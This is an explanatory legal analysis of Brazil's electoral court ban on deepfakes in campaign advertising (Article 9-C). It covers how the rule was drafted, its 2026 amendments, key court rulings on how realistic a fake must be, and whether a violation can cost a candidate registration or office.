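# Brazil's 2024 ban on deepfakes in election campaigns and its sanctions

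## What the rule says and where it came from

Brazil's highest electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), banned deepfakes in election campaigns on 27 February 2024, ahead of that year's elections for mayors and city councils. The ban is Article 9-C of the court's resolution on electoral advertising. It forbids the use of synthetic audio or video of a person, whether living, dead or invented, to harm or favor a candidacy. The stated penalty is that the candidate loses their registration, which is the court's approval to run, or their mandate if they have already won. The TSE revised its advertising rules for the 2026 general election but did not change the wording of Article 9-C.

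### The electoral courts and their resolutions

Brazil has separate electoral courts, which organize elections and judge disputes about them. They consist of electoral judges in local districts, a Tribunal Regional Eleitoral (TRE) in each state, and the seven-member TSE in Brasília. Under the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.735, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), which deals with electoral offenses, local judges first hear cases about municipal elections, the TREs those about state and federal elections, and the TSE those about the presidential race. Cases about Article 9-C therefore began before local judges in 2024 and did not start in the higher courts until 2026. Appeals go to the higher courts. A dispute over an AI-altered TikTok video posted by a 2024 candidate for mayor of Fortaleza went from a lower court to the TRE of Ceará and then to the TSE. The website Election Judgments carries the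 TSE's judgment in English.

The TSE also writes rules. Law 9,504 of 1997, the general statute on elections, gives it until 5 March of an election year to issue the instructions needed to carry out the law. The court issues these as resolutions, after public hearings on the drafts. For campaign advertising it keeps one standing text, *Resolução nº 23.610, de 18 de dezembro de 2019* (2019), and amends it as elections approach. One of those amendments added Article 9-C.

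### How the court adopted the ban

Faked audio recordings of would-be mayors were already circulating before the 2024 campaign, and Congress had passed no general law on artificial intelligence. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) acted under its own rule-making power. According to IDP's *Construindo Consensos* (2024), a technical note from a university in Brasília, the court discussed its changes at public hearings in January, approved twelve resolutions on 27 February and published them on 1 March. Resolution 23.732 covered advertising. Cármen Lúcia was its rapporteur, the judge who prepares a text and recommends how the court should vote on it.

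The deepfake ban came from a public submission and was not in the draft that the court put out for comment. The TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024) sets the draft beside each submission and the rapporteur's decision on it. For AI, the draft mainly proposed a duty to label it. The draft did have an Article 9-C, but it covered the duties of internet platforms, which moved to Article 9-D in the final text. One submission proposed banning, in any electoral advertising, tools that synthesize human images or sounds in video and audio, with the words "deep fake" in brackets, and the rapporteur, Cármen Lúcia, accepted it.

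Unlike that submission, the final wording requires that the content be used to harm or favor a candidacy, and bans it even if the person has given permission. Another submission would have forbidden the use of a person's image or voice only without their express authorization. The rapporteur accepted that one in part, so the final text covers both living and dead people but makes no exception for consent.

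Cármen Lúcia rejected a proposal to allow deepfakes in advertising if the piece opened with a prominent warning. She rejected another to ban deepfakes made to spread the belief that the person shown was real, which would have tied the offense to deception. She also rejected a ban on all digital fabrication except improvements to picture or sound quality. The table gives no reasons, so it is hard to know how much thought went into each choice, but the drafters were aware of both labelled deepfakes and deepfakes that fool no one.

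The penalty also changed. For breaches of the labelling duty, the draft cited Article 323, § 1 of the Electoral Code, which makes it a crime to produce, offer or sell video with untrue content about parties or candidates. The draft also allowed "other measures" against the content but did not mention loss of registration or office. One submission, about manipulated content before the campaign period, raised lawsuits for abuse of power and misuse of the media, but the rapporteur rejected it. The final Article 9-C nevertheless classifies a violation as abuse of power and misuse of the media, with loss of registration or mandate as the penalty.

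Alexandre de Moraes, then president of the TSE, publicly warned that offenders would lose their registration or, if elected, their office. He did not mention that the law on abuse of power first requires a lawsuit and a finding that the violation was grave.

### Article 9-C, part by part

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) divides the article into an opening paragraph and two numbered ones.

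The opening paragraph prohibits electoral advertising, in any form, from using content fabricated or manipulated to spread facts that are "notoriously untrue" or out of context, if this could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. The content doesn't have to be made with AI. A newspaper page doctored with scissors and a photocopier would qualify if it met the other conditions. The 2024 amendments define artificial intelligence and synthetic content, but not "notoriously untrue".

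§ 1 is the deepfake ban, and it works differently. It covers synthetic content with these features:

- it is audio, video or a combination of the two;
- someone generated or manipulated it digitally;
- it creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person;
- someone uses it to harm or to favor a candidacy.

This list does not include falsehood or potential to damage the election. Read literally, the ban covers a candidate who publishes a flattering AI video of themselves, even with their own consent and an honest script. It also covers a campaign that recreates a dead politician to endorse its candidate, even if the family agrees. However, § 1 names only audio and video, while the resolution's general definition of synthetic content also includes still images, text and virtual objects. The main dispute about the rule is how literally to read it, and a 2026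 TSE ruling narrowed the definition.

§ 2 sets out the consequences of violating either the opening paragraph or § 1. Under § 2, a violation constitutes abuse of political power and misuse of the media, which are serious forms of electoral misconduct covered by a separate statute, and entails the loss of the candidate's registration or mandate. It also calls for an investigation under the criminal provision cited in the draft and leaves courts free to act against the advertisement itself. Under another new article, 9-H, removing the content does not rule out a fine. The same fake can therefore lead to removal of the post, a fine, or loss of the candidate's registration or mandate, depending on which kind of case someone brings and what the court finds.

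Electoral advertising is lawful only from 16 August of an election year, but the ban can also cover a deepfake released earlier, such as in May. Article 3-C, adopted in the same resolution, applies Articles 9-B and 9-C to political and electoral content outside the campaign period, so far as they fit.

### What campaigns may do with AI if they label it

The adjacent Article 9-B is much less strict. It allows campaigns to use AI to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images and sounds, or to change their speed, provided that whoever is responsible for the advertisement discloses it. The notice must be explicit, prominent and accessible, and must state that the content is fabricated or manipulated and which technology the campaign used. Audio must carry the notice at the start. Still images need a visible label and a mention in the audio description, video needs both the audio and still-image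 notices, and printed material needs a notice on every page or face that carries AI content.

No label is necessary for:

- adjustments that improve the quality of image or sound;
- graphic elements of a campaign's visual identity, such as logos and title sequences;
- customary marketing devices, for example a montage that makes candidates and supporters appear to have posed for a single photograph.

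Chatbots and avatars that talk to voters need the label too, and they may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

Articles 9-B and 9-C both mention creating, replacing and altering, so a campaign that reads only Article 9-B could get into serious trouble. Article 9-B generally permits a labeled AI-generated video of a flooded street. If the video also shows a synthetic version of the mayor in the water, to make the mayor look bad, § 1 of Article 9-C applies, and under its text the label is no defense. Failure to label content under Article 9-B leads to immediate removal and can also lead to an investigation under § 2 of Article 9-C, which covers loss of office.

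### The 2026 amendments

The TSE again issued new resolutions for the 2026 general election, after hearings on 3 to 5 February. Artigo 19 (2026), a freedom-of-expression organization, counts fourteen of them. The rapporteur this time, Nunes Marques, reported 326 contributions on advertising alone, and the court approved the text unanimously on 2 March.

The main addition in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) is a blackout around the vote. From 72 hours before to 24 hours after, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labelled. Nunes Marques said the aim was to keep out "unwanted surprises" at the most critical moment. Since § 1 of Article 9-C already forbids much AI audio and video of candidates all year round, the blackout probably has the most effect on material that was otherwise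 legal, such as a labelled AI picture of a candidate. It also applies without proof that the content was meant to harm or favor anyone.

Several smaller changes concern the companies that host or generate such content:

- Platforms that sell promotion of political content must give advertisers a field in which to declare AI use.
- Providers of AI systems may not recommend candidates or express electoral preferences, even if a user asks them to.
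- Providers of AI systems may not create or alter images that show a candidate in scenes of sex or nudity.
- A platform that fails to remove synthetic content at once during the electoral period now shares liability if the content breaks any of the resolution's prohibitions; the 2024 version had attached this liability to synthetic content only for breaches of the labelling rules.

These rules were in place when campaign advertising began on 16 August, according to O Popular's *Eleições 2026 terão novas regras para uso de inteligência artificial* (2026).

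The amendment did not change the text of Article 9-C. It goes from Article 9-B to Article 9-D with no entry for 9-C. The wording in force that the TSE reprinted in its table of submissions for 2026 also matches the 2024 wording, with a note that the court's draft proposed no change. However, the TSE indirectly widened § 2 of Article 9-C, the paragraph on loss of office, by adding violations of the blackout to the breaches of Article 9-B that can lead to an investigation under it.

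### Proposals the court refused in 2026

Members of the public asked for changes to Article 9-C, and the TSE's table shows that the rapporteur rejected each one, again without giving reasons. One submission proposed banning synthetic content that imitates the electoral authorities, such as a fake official notice about voting procedure, and sending corrective notices to users who had seen an unlawful fake. Another proposed a full rewrite that would have allowed labelled AI content if it did not deceptively simulate a real person. It would also have presumed unlabelled content unlawful until the person responsible showed that it could not harm the election.

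An unsuccessful submission filed under Article 9-B proposed a specific fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 for fabricated content that spreads notorious falsehoods. The submission argued that the fine courts were then using came from a provision originally about anonymous speech, and that its reach was still debated. A more general proposal, which also failed, would have limited "knowingly untrue facts" to claims that anyone can recognize as false on sight.

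The refusal with the most bearing on later cases concerned § 1. A submission proposed confining the ban to content that realistically simulates a person, "with concrete potential" to mislead voters about who is speaking or whether the recording is authentic. The argument was that the danger lies in deception, and that banning the technology itself would also prohibit legitimate uses. Nunes Marques did not accept the proposal. The text therefore remains as broad as it was in 2024, which gives some support to judges who apply § 1 without asking whether anyone could have been fooled. That support is limited because he gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the court rejected the idea or thought the existing words already allowed for it.

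## What counts as a forbidden deepfake

In March 2026 the TSE declined to add a deception test to § 1 of Article 9-C. In May it ruled unanimously that the ban applies to a fake video even without proof that it could mislead anyone. On 1 September it interpreted the unchanged wording of § 1 more narrowly, so the ban now covers only deepfakes that are realistic enough to pass for genuine recordings and are part of electoral advertising.

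### What the words cover

§ 1 applies to synthetic audio, video or both. Content is synthetic if someone generated or significantly modified it with digital technology, so both a manual face swap in editing software and a clip from an AI model qualify. A fake photograph falls outside § 1, though it may violate the article's opening paragraph if it spreads a damaging falsehood. But a September 2024 news item on the TSE's website, which IDP summarizes, described the ban as covering AI videos, photos and audio meant to spread false content.

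It can be hard to prove that a video is synthetic. In March 2026 the TSE added Article 9-I, which lets a judge shift the burden of proof to the defendant if proving digital manipulation would be too onerous for the person suing. The defendant must then show how and at which stages they used AI, and that the information is true. Proving truth helps little under § 1, because that provision on its face also covers accurate content.

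The content must also create, replace or alter a person's image or voice. According to IDP's technical note, the preposition *para* ("in order to") suggests that § 1 bans only synthetic content made for that purpose, and that campaigns may generate other synthetic content. An AI rendering of a promised hospital would be allowed under § 1 as long as it contained no synthetic people or voices.

The person can be living, dead or fictitious, and "fictitious" is the hardest term to apply. An invented nurse who praises the mayor in a fake testimonial could mislead voters, so a court would have reason to ban the video. But a cartoon mascot is also a fictitious person, and so, arguably, is the anonymous computer voice that narrates a clip. In August 2024, the TRE of Mato Grosso do Sul considered such a voice in a video mocking the potholes of Bela Vista, which had appeared on a city councilor's social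 media. The court held that text-to-speech narration alone does not make a video a deepfake.

Finally, the purpose must be to harm or favor a candidacy. Courts have sometimes read this requirement loosely. In Uberlândia, a candidate for deputy mayor posted a labelled AI video in which his dead grandfather, a four-term mayor, hugs him. The TRE of Minas Gerais acknowledged that the post was about the grandfather's birthday but still ordered its removal. It said the ban is total, whether or not the content misleads voters.

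Ruling out consent as a defense makes sense if the aim is to protect voters rather than the person shown.

### Does a deepfake have to be convincing?

§ 1 does not require content to be false or potentially damaging. The argument that content must be realistic to count rests largely on the words "deep fake", which appear in brackets at the end of § 1. Realism is irrelevant if those words only name everything described before them, but it matters a great deal if they have their usual meaning, because the definitions that IDP collects from the research literature refer to hyper-realistic videos and to fakes that appear authentic.

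In 2024, Brazil's regional electoral courts (TREs) disagreed about whether a crude or unconvincing fake counts as a deepfake. In São Paulo, Tabata Amaral, who was preparing to run for mayor, posted a video with the face of the incumbent, Ricardo Nunes, on the body of Ken from the film *Barbie*. The state's TRE took "deep fake" literally, as a deep falsification that makes it hard to tell reality from manipulation, and ruled that the video was not one. The TRE of Rio Grande do Sul held that a crude montage made without AI or sophisticated technique is not a deepfake. In the Uberlândia case, the TRE of Minas Gerais treated how convincing the video was as irrelevant.

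§ 1 has no exception for satire either. The TRE of Maranhão nevertheless protected a satirical video made with a rudimentary deepfake, according to *Inteligência Artificial e Democracia* (2024), an article in the journal of the TRE of Ceará. The video contained no explicit request to vote against anyone, no clear attack on a person's honor and no knowingly false fact, so the court did not treat it as unlawful early campaigning. Under this reasoning, a video that isn't electoral advertising falls outside § 1, so the court doesn't have to decide what counts as a deepfake. The TSE reasoned similarly in September 2026.

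### Criticism of the definition

Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026) explain in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that technology has made the definition harder to apply. The classic deepfake swapped a face in an existing video, but generative AI can now produce much the same result from a text prompt, without an original video. The resolution doesn't specify how courts should distinguish the labelled content that Article 9-B permits from the deepfakes that § 1 bans, so each side in a lawsuit can pick whichever provision suits it.

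Coura and colleagues give the example of Amaral's campaign, which by their account first used a deepfake, then replaced it with a piece made by a different technique that the electoral courts did not prohibit. They also object to the consent clause because it covers avatars, dubbing and voice clones that candidates might use to save money or make their campaigns more accessible, with no intention to deceive.

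Coura and colleagues propose confining § 1 to content that reuses identifiable existing material to simulate a real person, living or dead. Labelled AI content that imitates nobody in particular would be legal, and falsehoods would come under the opening paragraph whatever tool the campaign used. This would be an improvement because it would allow AI narrators and invented characters. But the draft would still forbid candidates to clone themselves from existing recordings, even with a label, so it keeps much of the overreach that Coura and colleagues criticize. A court would also have to find out whether the maker started from existing footage, although they concede that the finished videos can look almost identical. They sent their proposals to the TSE for the February 2026 hearings, without success.

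### The Fortaleza ruling

In May 2026 the full TSE sided with the courts that wanted a total ban. The TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026) concerned Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024. He had posted a TikTok video that used AI to alter the speech of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo so that they appeared to endorse him. They said "Closed with Leitão", a literal translation of a Portuguese expression for backing someone.

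A local judge fined Leitão R$15,000. The TRE of Ceará cancelled the fine because it did not think such a video could favor or harm a candidacy. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the rapporteur at the TSE, restored the fine, ruling alone, and Leitão appealed to the full court.

His lawyers argued that the rule targets subtle manipulation that viewers cannot detect, whereas this was an obvious joke with crude editing. They cited a Supreme Court ruling that protects satire and exaggeration. They also said that regional courts had agreed to require an appearance of truth, an overstatement given the Minas Gerais court's decision. Finally, they argued that § 1 depends on the opening paragraph, so content must meet the conditions there to count as an illegal deepfake.

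All seven judges rejected the appeal in an online session that ended on 8 May. Villas Bôas Cueva wrote that falsifying digital content for electoral purposes is enough to break the ban, "regardless of proof of potential to mislead the voter", because the prohibition has an "objective nature". He relied on two earlier decisions by single judges. In one, André Mendonça upheld a fine over a video in which Donald Trump appeared to support a local candidate.

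The judgment does not directly address the argument about satire and discusses the content's purpose only briefly. The TRE had looked for a likely effect on the race, while Villas Bôas Cueva seems to have found the purpose in the simulated support itself. That reading is closer to the text of the rule, which concerns the content's purpose and doesn't require it to be effective.

### Mendonça's order and his proposed definition

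By August, the court was giving more weight to realism. Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy, had posted an Instagram video of an imaginary football match in which President Lula's team beats its political opponents. The video included lifelike images of Lula, Farias himself and Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator who was preparing to run for president. Bolsonaro's party, the Liberal Party (PL), sued.

The TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) reproduces Mendonça's preliminary order, which gave Instagram and Farias 24 hours to take the post down. He accepted that satire, sporting metaphors and exaggeration do not by themselves justify court intervention, but he ordered the removal because the figures did not look like caricatures or obvious inventions and the video carried no AI notice. He refused the PL's requests for automatic blocking of copies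 and for removal across other platforms. The full court confirmed the order unanimously on 14 August.

The order forbids Farias to repost the video without a label, implying that he may repost it with one. That is consistent with Article 9-B but not with § 1, under which a label makes no difference. Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but wrote separately that Farias had broken both articles. In his view, § 1 is objective, and the falsehood lies in attributing to a person words they never spoke, even if the message is meant to help them.

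On 25 August, Mendonça proposed a general definition in a decision ordering the removal of a video of Flávio Bolsonaro. According to Gazeta de Novo's *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE* (2026), he would call synthetic audio or video a deepfake only if its realism makes it objectively capable of creating a "false perception of authenticity". A court would have to decide whether the content could pass as authentic, which the Fortaleza ruling had made unnecessary. It would not need evidence that anyone believed the fake.

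### The AI Jair Bolsonaro

The PL made Flávio Bolsonaro its presidential candidate at a convention in São Paulo in July. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, was in prison for leading a coup attempt, but an AI-generated version of him appeared at the event. AP (2026) reports that it seemed to urge the audience "to open arms" for his son and support his campaign. The convention was also streamed live on social media.

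Brasil da Esperança, a federation of Lula's Workers' Party and two smaller parties, asked the TSE for an urgent order against the video, arguing that it was illegal early campaigning and a forbidden deepfake. Nunes Marques, by then president of the TSE, and Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court had already taken opposite sides in the case, according to Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026).

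The TSE used its ruling of 1 September to define a deepfake. Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) gives three criteria:

- the content is synthetic;
- it is realistic enough to confuse voters;
- it creates or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person.

Nunes Marques, the rapporteur, said that stylized avatars, drawings and caricatures that do not look real fall outside the definition. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) words the realism requirement differently: the content must be realistic enough to simulate a genuine recording. The difference could matter for labelled content.

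AP reports that the definition passed by 5 to 2. Meio News reports that the justices also voted 5 to 2 that the ban applies only to electoral advertising, with Villas Bôas Cueva and Azevedo Marques in the minority. Both counts are probably right, because Terra reports that the same two also disagreed with the definition.

The court then voted 4 to 3 not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro. Nunes Marques held that the convention took place before the campaign and that the video was not electoral advertising. He saw no attempt to get around electoral law. Mendonça, Antonio Carlos Ferreira and Dias Toffoli joined him. Every judge in the majority except Toffoli, who was not on the panel in May, had voted for the Fortaleza ruling.

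In that case, Villas Bôas Cueva kept to his position that synthetic content made to harm or favor a candidacy is a deepfake, however unrealistic it looks. Azevedo Marques said the existing resolution already bans deepfakes broadly. Estela Aranha apparently accepted the new definition, since only two judges opposed it, but she joined the dissenters on the outcome. All three argued that even if the video was lawful inside a party convention, it became unlawful once it was streamed live on social media.

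The majority held that streaming a convention does not automatically turn an endorsement into early campaigning. Courts should consider the content, language, intended audience and context. The dissenters have a good point about audience, at least, because a message that is internal business when shown to party members in a hall also reaches voters when it is streamed publicly.

### Does the September reading fit the text?

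The words "electoral advertising" appear in the opening paragraph of Article 9-C but not in § 1. There is still a respectable argument for reading them into § 1, because Brazilian drafting rules, as Coura and colleagues point out in another context, treat the paragraphs of an article as additions or exceptions to its opening rule. On that reading, § 1 is also a rule about electoral advertising.

In May, Leitão's lawyers argued that § 1 depends on the opening paragraph, and they lost. The TSE applied § 1 without that paragraph's conditions on falsehood and damage. But in September it relied on the same paragraph to limit § 1 to electoral advertising. A court could justify treating the limit and the conditions differently, because the limit concerns where the rule applies and the conditions concern what it forbids, but it would need to explain why.

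Article 3-C, which extends the ban to "political-electoral content" outside the campaign period, is a bigger obstacle. The TSE defines such content to include anything about elections, parties or candidates, which plainly covers a former president urging support for a presidential candidate. If § 1 covers only electoral advertising, Article 3-C does much less than it appears to. The majority could cite the qualification that the rules apply only so far as they fit, and argue that they do not fit an internal party event. The thesis, as Meio News reports it, does not mention Article 3-C, so it is unclear whether the majority made this argument.

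Under Article 3-A, punishable early advertising includes electoral content spread through a form or instrument that the rules forbid during the campaign, even if nobody asks for votes. A realistic deepfake is such an instrument, so using one to promote a candidate in July would be early advertising, and the limit adopted in September would not exempt it. The TRE of Minas Gerais reasoned similarly in the Uberlândia case.

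Article 3 of the resolution gives some support to the majority's position on the live stream, since it allows parties and prospective candidates to stream certain pre-campaign events, including party meetings, on their own channels. But permission to stream an event doesn't determine what a party may show there.

The text supports limiting the ban to realistic content only through the bracketed term "deep fake". Nunes Marques himself had refused in March to write such a limit into § 1. There are good reasons to want one, above all to protect satire, but the September ruling looks more like an amendment than an interpretation.

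### Three examples

The two tests give different results even for ordinary campaign material. Suppose a campaign publishes each of these videos as an advertisement in September, so the limit to electoral advertising excludes none of them.

| Video | May test | September test |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious cartoon of an opponent | Probably unlawful | Lawful under § 1 |
| A labelled, realistic avatar of a candidate, made with consent | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |
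| An implausible celebrity endorsement | Unlawful | Depends on how real the recording looks |

An animated cartoon made to harm an opponent's candidacy is digital video that creates an image of a living person. Under the TSE's May reasoning, that should be enough to make it a forbidden deepfake, although the Fortaleza video altered images of real people, so the TSE did not have to decide about drawings. The September exclusion of caricatures protects the cartoon, but it may not protect one that uses a convincing clone of the opponent's voice, because § 1 covers voices separately from images.

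The rules on consent did not change in September, so the avatar's legality depends on whether labelling it is enough. If the test is whether the avatar looks like a genuine recording, it is forbidden with or without a notice. If the test is whether voters could be confused, the campaign can argue that a prominent notice prevents confusion, and Mendonça's order to Farias gives that argument some support. However, § 1 would then add little to Article 9-B, which already requires the notice. The TSE also rejected a proposal in 2024 to allow deepfakes that open with a warning.

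For the celebrity endorsement, a court would have to decide whether the recording or the message must be realistic. Few voters would expect Taylor Swift to endorse a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, but they might still mistake a well-made clip for real footage. The September definition is about how the content looks, so an absurd message is probably not a defense by itself. Crude editing might be. Leitão's lawyers described his video as crudely edited, so they would have had a much better case in September than in May.

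## How a violation can cost a candidate registration or office

A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose registration or office only through a lawsuit for abuse of power, normally the AIJE (*ação de investigação judicial eleitoral*). A complaint against irregular advertising is quicker and can lead to removal of the ad and a fine, but not to loss of registration or office. Lawyers disagree about whether every violation of Article 9-C is automatically abuse of power, or whether a court must also find that the case was grave. The text of § 2 partly supports the automatic reading, but the statute behind it requires the case to be grave.

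### The complaint: removal and a fine

In a complaint (*representação*), a judge can order a platform to take the advertisement down and can later fine the person responsible. Article 9-H applies the fine in Article 57-D of Law 9,504, which ranges from R$5,000 to R$30,000. The publisher pays the fine, and so does a candidate who benefited, if there is proof that the candidate knew about the advertisement beforehand.

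Article 57-D is an odd basis for this fine. The fine is for violating the article, which guarantees free expression online during campaigns and bans anonymity. The TSE fined Evandro Leitão over the Fortaleza video even though he had posted it under his own name. Courts usually read penalties narrowly, so there is a good argument that the fine shouldn't apply to people who identify themselves.

The TSE rejected that argument in cases from the 2022 elections. Instituto Sivis' *Regulação eleitoral digital comentada* (2024), a commentary by lawyers and academics, reproduces one of the judgments, written by Alexandre de Moraes. He reasoned that Article 57-D does not expressly limit the fine to anonymous posts. He thought the article's purpose is to keep campaign information sound, so it can cover fake news that damages an opponent's honor. He also rejected the objection that the court had changed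 its interpretation too close to the election, because the conduct was already illegal and only the penalty had changed.

The lack of an express limit is a weak basis for a fine, since a penalty needs a rule that covers the conduct. Moraes was also dealing with false attacks on opponents, and fining someone for a flattering deepfake would extend his reasoning further. But Article 9-H now expressly applies the fine to violations of Article 9-C, so a defendant would have to challenge the resolution itself. Article 9-H does not mention the labelling duty in Article 9-B. Carvalho and Goltzman, two contributors to the commentary, conclude that a missing label can lead to removal of the content but not to a fine, because only a statute can authorize a fine.

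Before the 2024 vote, Tavares, an appeals judge in Rio de Janeiro, pointed out in *Inteligência Artificial e Deepfakes* that judges have to assess technical evidence about deepfakes in very little time. Article 9-I, the 2026 rule on shifting the burden of proof, makes it easier for the person suing to prove their case.

The TSE wrote Article 9-I for *representações* about synthetic content. Complementary Law 64/1990 uses the same word for the request that opens an AIJE, so a plaintiff could try to invoke the article in an AIJE too. A court should be reluctant to allow this when someone's office is at stake. Even if the court allowed it, the defendant would have to prove only that the content was lawful, and the plaintiff would still have to show who was responsible and why the case was grave.

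### The AIJE, step by step

Article 22 of Complementary Law 64/1990 sets the rules for the AIJE. TRE-CE's *Lei Complementar n.º 64/1990*, an annotated edition from the electoral court of Ceará, has the text that applied in 2024. Congresso Nacional's *Lei Complementar nº 219, de 29 de setembro de 2025* (2025) changed how long several kinds of ineligibility last but did not amend Article 22. The president vetoed a change to a separate clause on ineligibility for abuse of power. The party Rede Sustentabilidade has challenged the 2025 law in the Supreme Court, but the AIJE doesn't depend on the outcome.

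A case goes through these steps:

1. A party, coalition, candidate or electoral prosecutor files the lawsuit with an account of the facts and initial evidence. An ordinary voter can't file one, and neither can a singer whose face appears in a fake, although either could take the evidence to prosecutors.
2. The plaintiff must file by the *diplomação*, the formal certification of the winners in December.
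3. The judge can suspend the conduct at once. The defendant has five days to respond, submit documents and name up to six witnesses.
4. The court hears the witnesses and makes any further inquiries. It can also order third parties to hand over documents.
5. After final arguments the court decides, even if the winner has already taken office.

The time limits in Article 22 add up to about three weeks, but real cases can take years.

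The plaintiff has to prove that someone committed a form of abuse recognized by law for the benefit of a candidate or party. Article 6 of the TSE's resolution on electoral offenses forbids courts to invent new categories of abuse. For a deepfake, the obvious category is misuse of the media. The evidence must be solid. *Temas Selecionados* (2021), a digest from the electoral court of Sergipe (TRE-SE), includes a case about sham candidacies in 2016 that failed because the plaintiffs had only circumstantial evidence.

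Finally, the court must find gravity, which under Article 22 depends only on how serious the circumstances were, not on whether the conduct could have changed the result. Under Article 7 of the resolution on electoral offenses, judges consider how reprehensible the conduct was and its repercussions in that election. The margin of victory therefore cannot by itself establish guilt or protect a candidate from losing office.

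In 2021, the TSE voted 6 to 1 to remove Fernando Francischini from the Paraná state legislature over a live Facebook video in which he claimed that voting machines were rigged. He was a federal deputy when he made the video on election day in 2018, while people were still voting, and he won his state seat that day. The court also barred him from running for eight years from the 2018 election. It held that social networks count as media under Article 22, and it found the case grave because of what he claimed, when he claimed it and how many people the video reached.

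A separate lawsuit, the AIME, can be filed within 15 days after certification. The Constitution limits it to abuse of economic power, corruption and fraud, so misuse of the media is not enough by itself. A plaintiff might argue that a deepfake is fraud, since the TSE's resolution defines fraud to include acts that can deceive voters.

### Candidates who benefited but did not make the video

Under Article 22, a candidate who directly benefited from the abuse loses their registration or, after the election, their *diploma*, the certificate that entitles a winner to take office. The court also annuls the candidate's votes. Only people who contributed to the abuse become ineligible to run for eight years, and only if the plaintiff included them in the lawsuit.

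A mayor could therefore lose office over a supporter's deepfake even if the mayor had no part in making it. Only the supporter would be barred from running at the next election. Removing the mayor seems harsh, but otherwise a campaign could leave violations to volunteers and keep any office it won.

Article 9-C, § 2, refers to loss of "the registration or the mandate" without specifying whose. If a stranger posts a fake to harm one of five candidates, a court can't tell from § 2 alone which of the other four, if any, should lose their registration. It has to determine under Article 22 who directly benefited.

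### Is every violation abuse of power?

Under § 2, a violation *configura* (roughly, "constitutes" or "amounts to") abuse of political power and misuse of the media. If § 2 is read as applying automatically, a court that finds a forbidden deepfake has also found abuse, and the candidate loses registration or office.

The best argument for this reading is the verb in § 2. On the day the TSE adopted § 2, it also approved the resolution on electoral offenses, which says online disinformation *pode configurar* ("may constitute") misuse of the media, so the judges evidently knew how to leave room for discretion. Baqueiro, Santana and Falcão approve of the firm wording of § 2 in *O uso da inteligência artificial na propaganda eleitoral*, and Moraes's 2024 warning to offenders also fits this reading. But none of them addressed gravity, so it is unclear whether they would have dropped that requirement.

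Elder Maia Goltzman, a former adviser to a TSE judge, disagrees in the Instituto Sivis commentary. He considers it obvious that courts must weigh the gravity of a violation, and writes that a simple use without much harm certainly can't remove anyone from elected office. He still reads the ban broadly and would apply it even to an absurd video of Leonardo DiCaprio and Cher asking for votes in perfect Portuguese, but he reserves the heaviest penalty for serious cases. Tavares likewise describes revocation and ineligibility as sanctions for "the most serious cases".

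The TSE's own texts also support Goltzman's view. The resolution on electoral offenses also uses *configura* for mass messaging with disinformation, and cites two 2021 judgments as authority. In those cases the TSE dismissed the lawsuits against Jair Bolsonaro and his running mate because the plaintiffs had not proved gravity, so the verb can't mean that gravity is unnecessary. The TSE explicitly relaxed the requirement for diverting public money meant for women's candidacies, which it treats as grave whatever the amount, but Article 9-C contains no similar wording.

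§ 2 still has a purpose even if only serious violations can cost a candidate registration or office. It specifies which kind of abuse a deepfake falls under, so a plaintiff doesn't have to argue that a fake video on Instagram can be misuse of the media. The court then decides whether the fake was serious enough.

### The problem with "political power"

In Brazilian electoral law, abuse of political power means using public office to distort an election. Article 19 of Complementary Law 64/1990 refers to abuse of a function, position or job in public administration. A mayor who has city employees produce a deepfake of an opponent fits that description, but a shopkeeper running for the first time has no public power to abuse.

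§ 2 nevertheless treats every violation as abuse of political power, whoever commits it. Taken literally, this extends the category beyond its statutory definition. The mistake probably makes little practical difference, because misuse of the media carries the same penalties and doesn't require the offender to hold office. The TSE found that Francischini, then a federal deputy, had both abused political power and misused the media.

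The TSE worded Article 6, § 4 of its resolution on electoral offenses more cautiously. The 2024 version used the phrase "may constitute", covered false or out-of-context information, and did not mention AI. In 2026, *Resolução nº 23.757* changed the phrase to "constitutes" and added AI-generated or AI-modified content that violates electoral rules.

| Provision | Misuse of the media | Abuse of political power | Abuse of economic power |
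|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9-C, § 2 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Article 6, § 4 (2024) | Possibly | Possibly, depending on the circumstances | Possibly, depending on the circumstances |
| Article 6, § 4 (2026) | Yes | Depends on the circumstances | Depends on the circumstances |

The two provisions now conflict on political power. A court could resolve the conflict by following the 2026 text, which is newer and closer to the statute, and asking whether the offender actually used a public position.

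The TSE is very unlikely to have intended the 2026 change to make loss of office automatic, although its deliberate choice of the stronger verb, "constitutes", seems to support that reading. The change covers synthetic content that breaks any electoral rule, including the duty to label. If "constitutes" meant automatic loss of office, a mayor could be removed because the campaign forgot to label an AI-generated image of a sunset. Article 9-B only allows an investigation in such a case.

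### Can the TSE create this penalty?

The legality objection to § 2 runs as follows:

1. Under Article 105 of Law 9,504, the TSE may issue instructions for carrying out the law, but may not restrict rights or create sanctions different from the statutory ones.
2. No statute bans deepfakes in election campaigns.
3. No statute takes away registration or office for using a deepfake as such. Complementary Law 64/1990 does so for grave abuse of power.
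4. § 2 takes them away for any violation of Article 9-C.
5. Therefore § 2 creates a new sanction, and the TSE had no power to adopt it.

Nunes Marques accepted the limit in Article 105 when he presented the 2026 changes, reminding his colleagues that they could not create sanctions beyond those "provided for in law". Goltzman agrees that the ban has no counterpart in statute and adds that, on a traditional view, only a statute can prohibit conduct.

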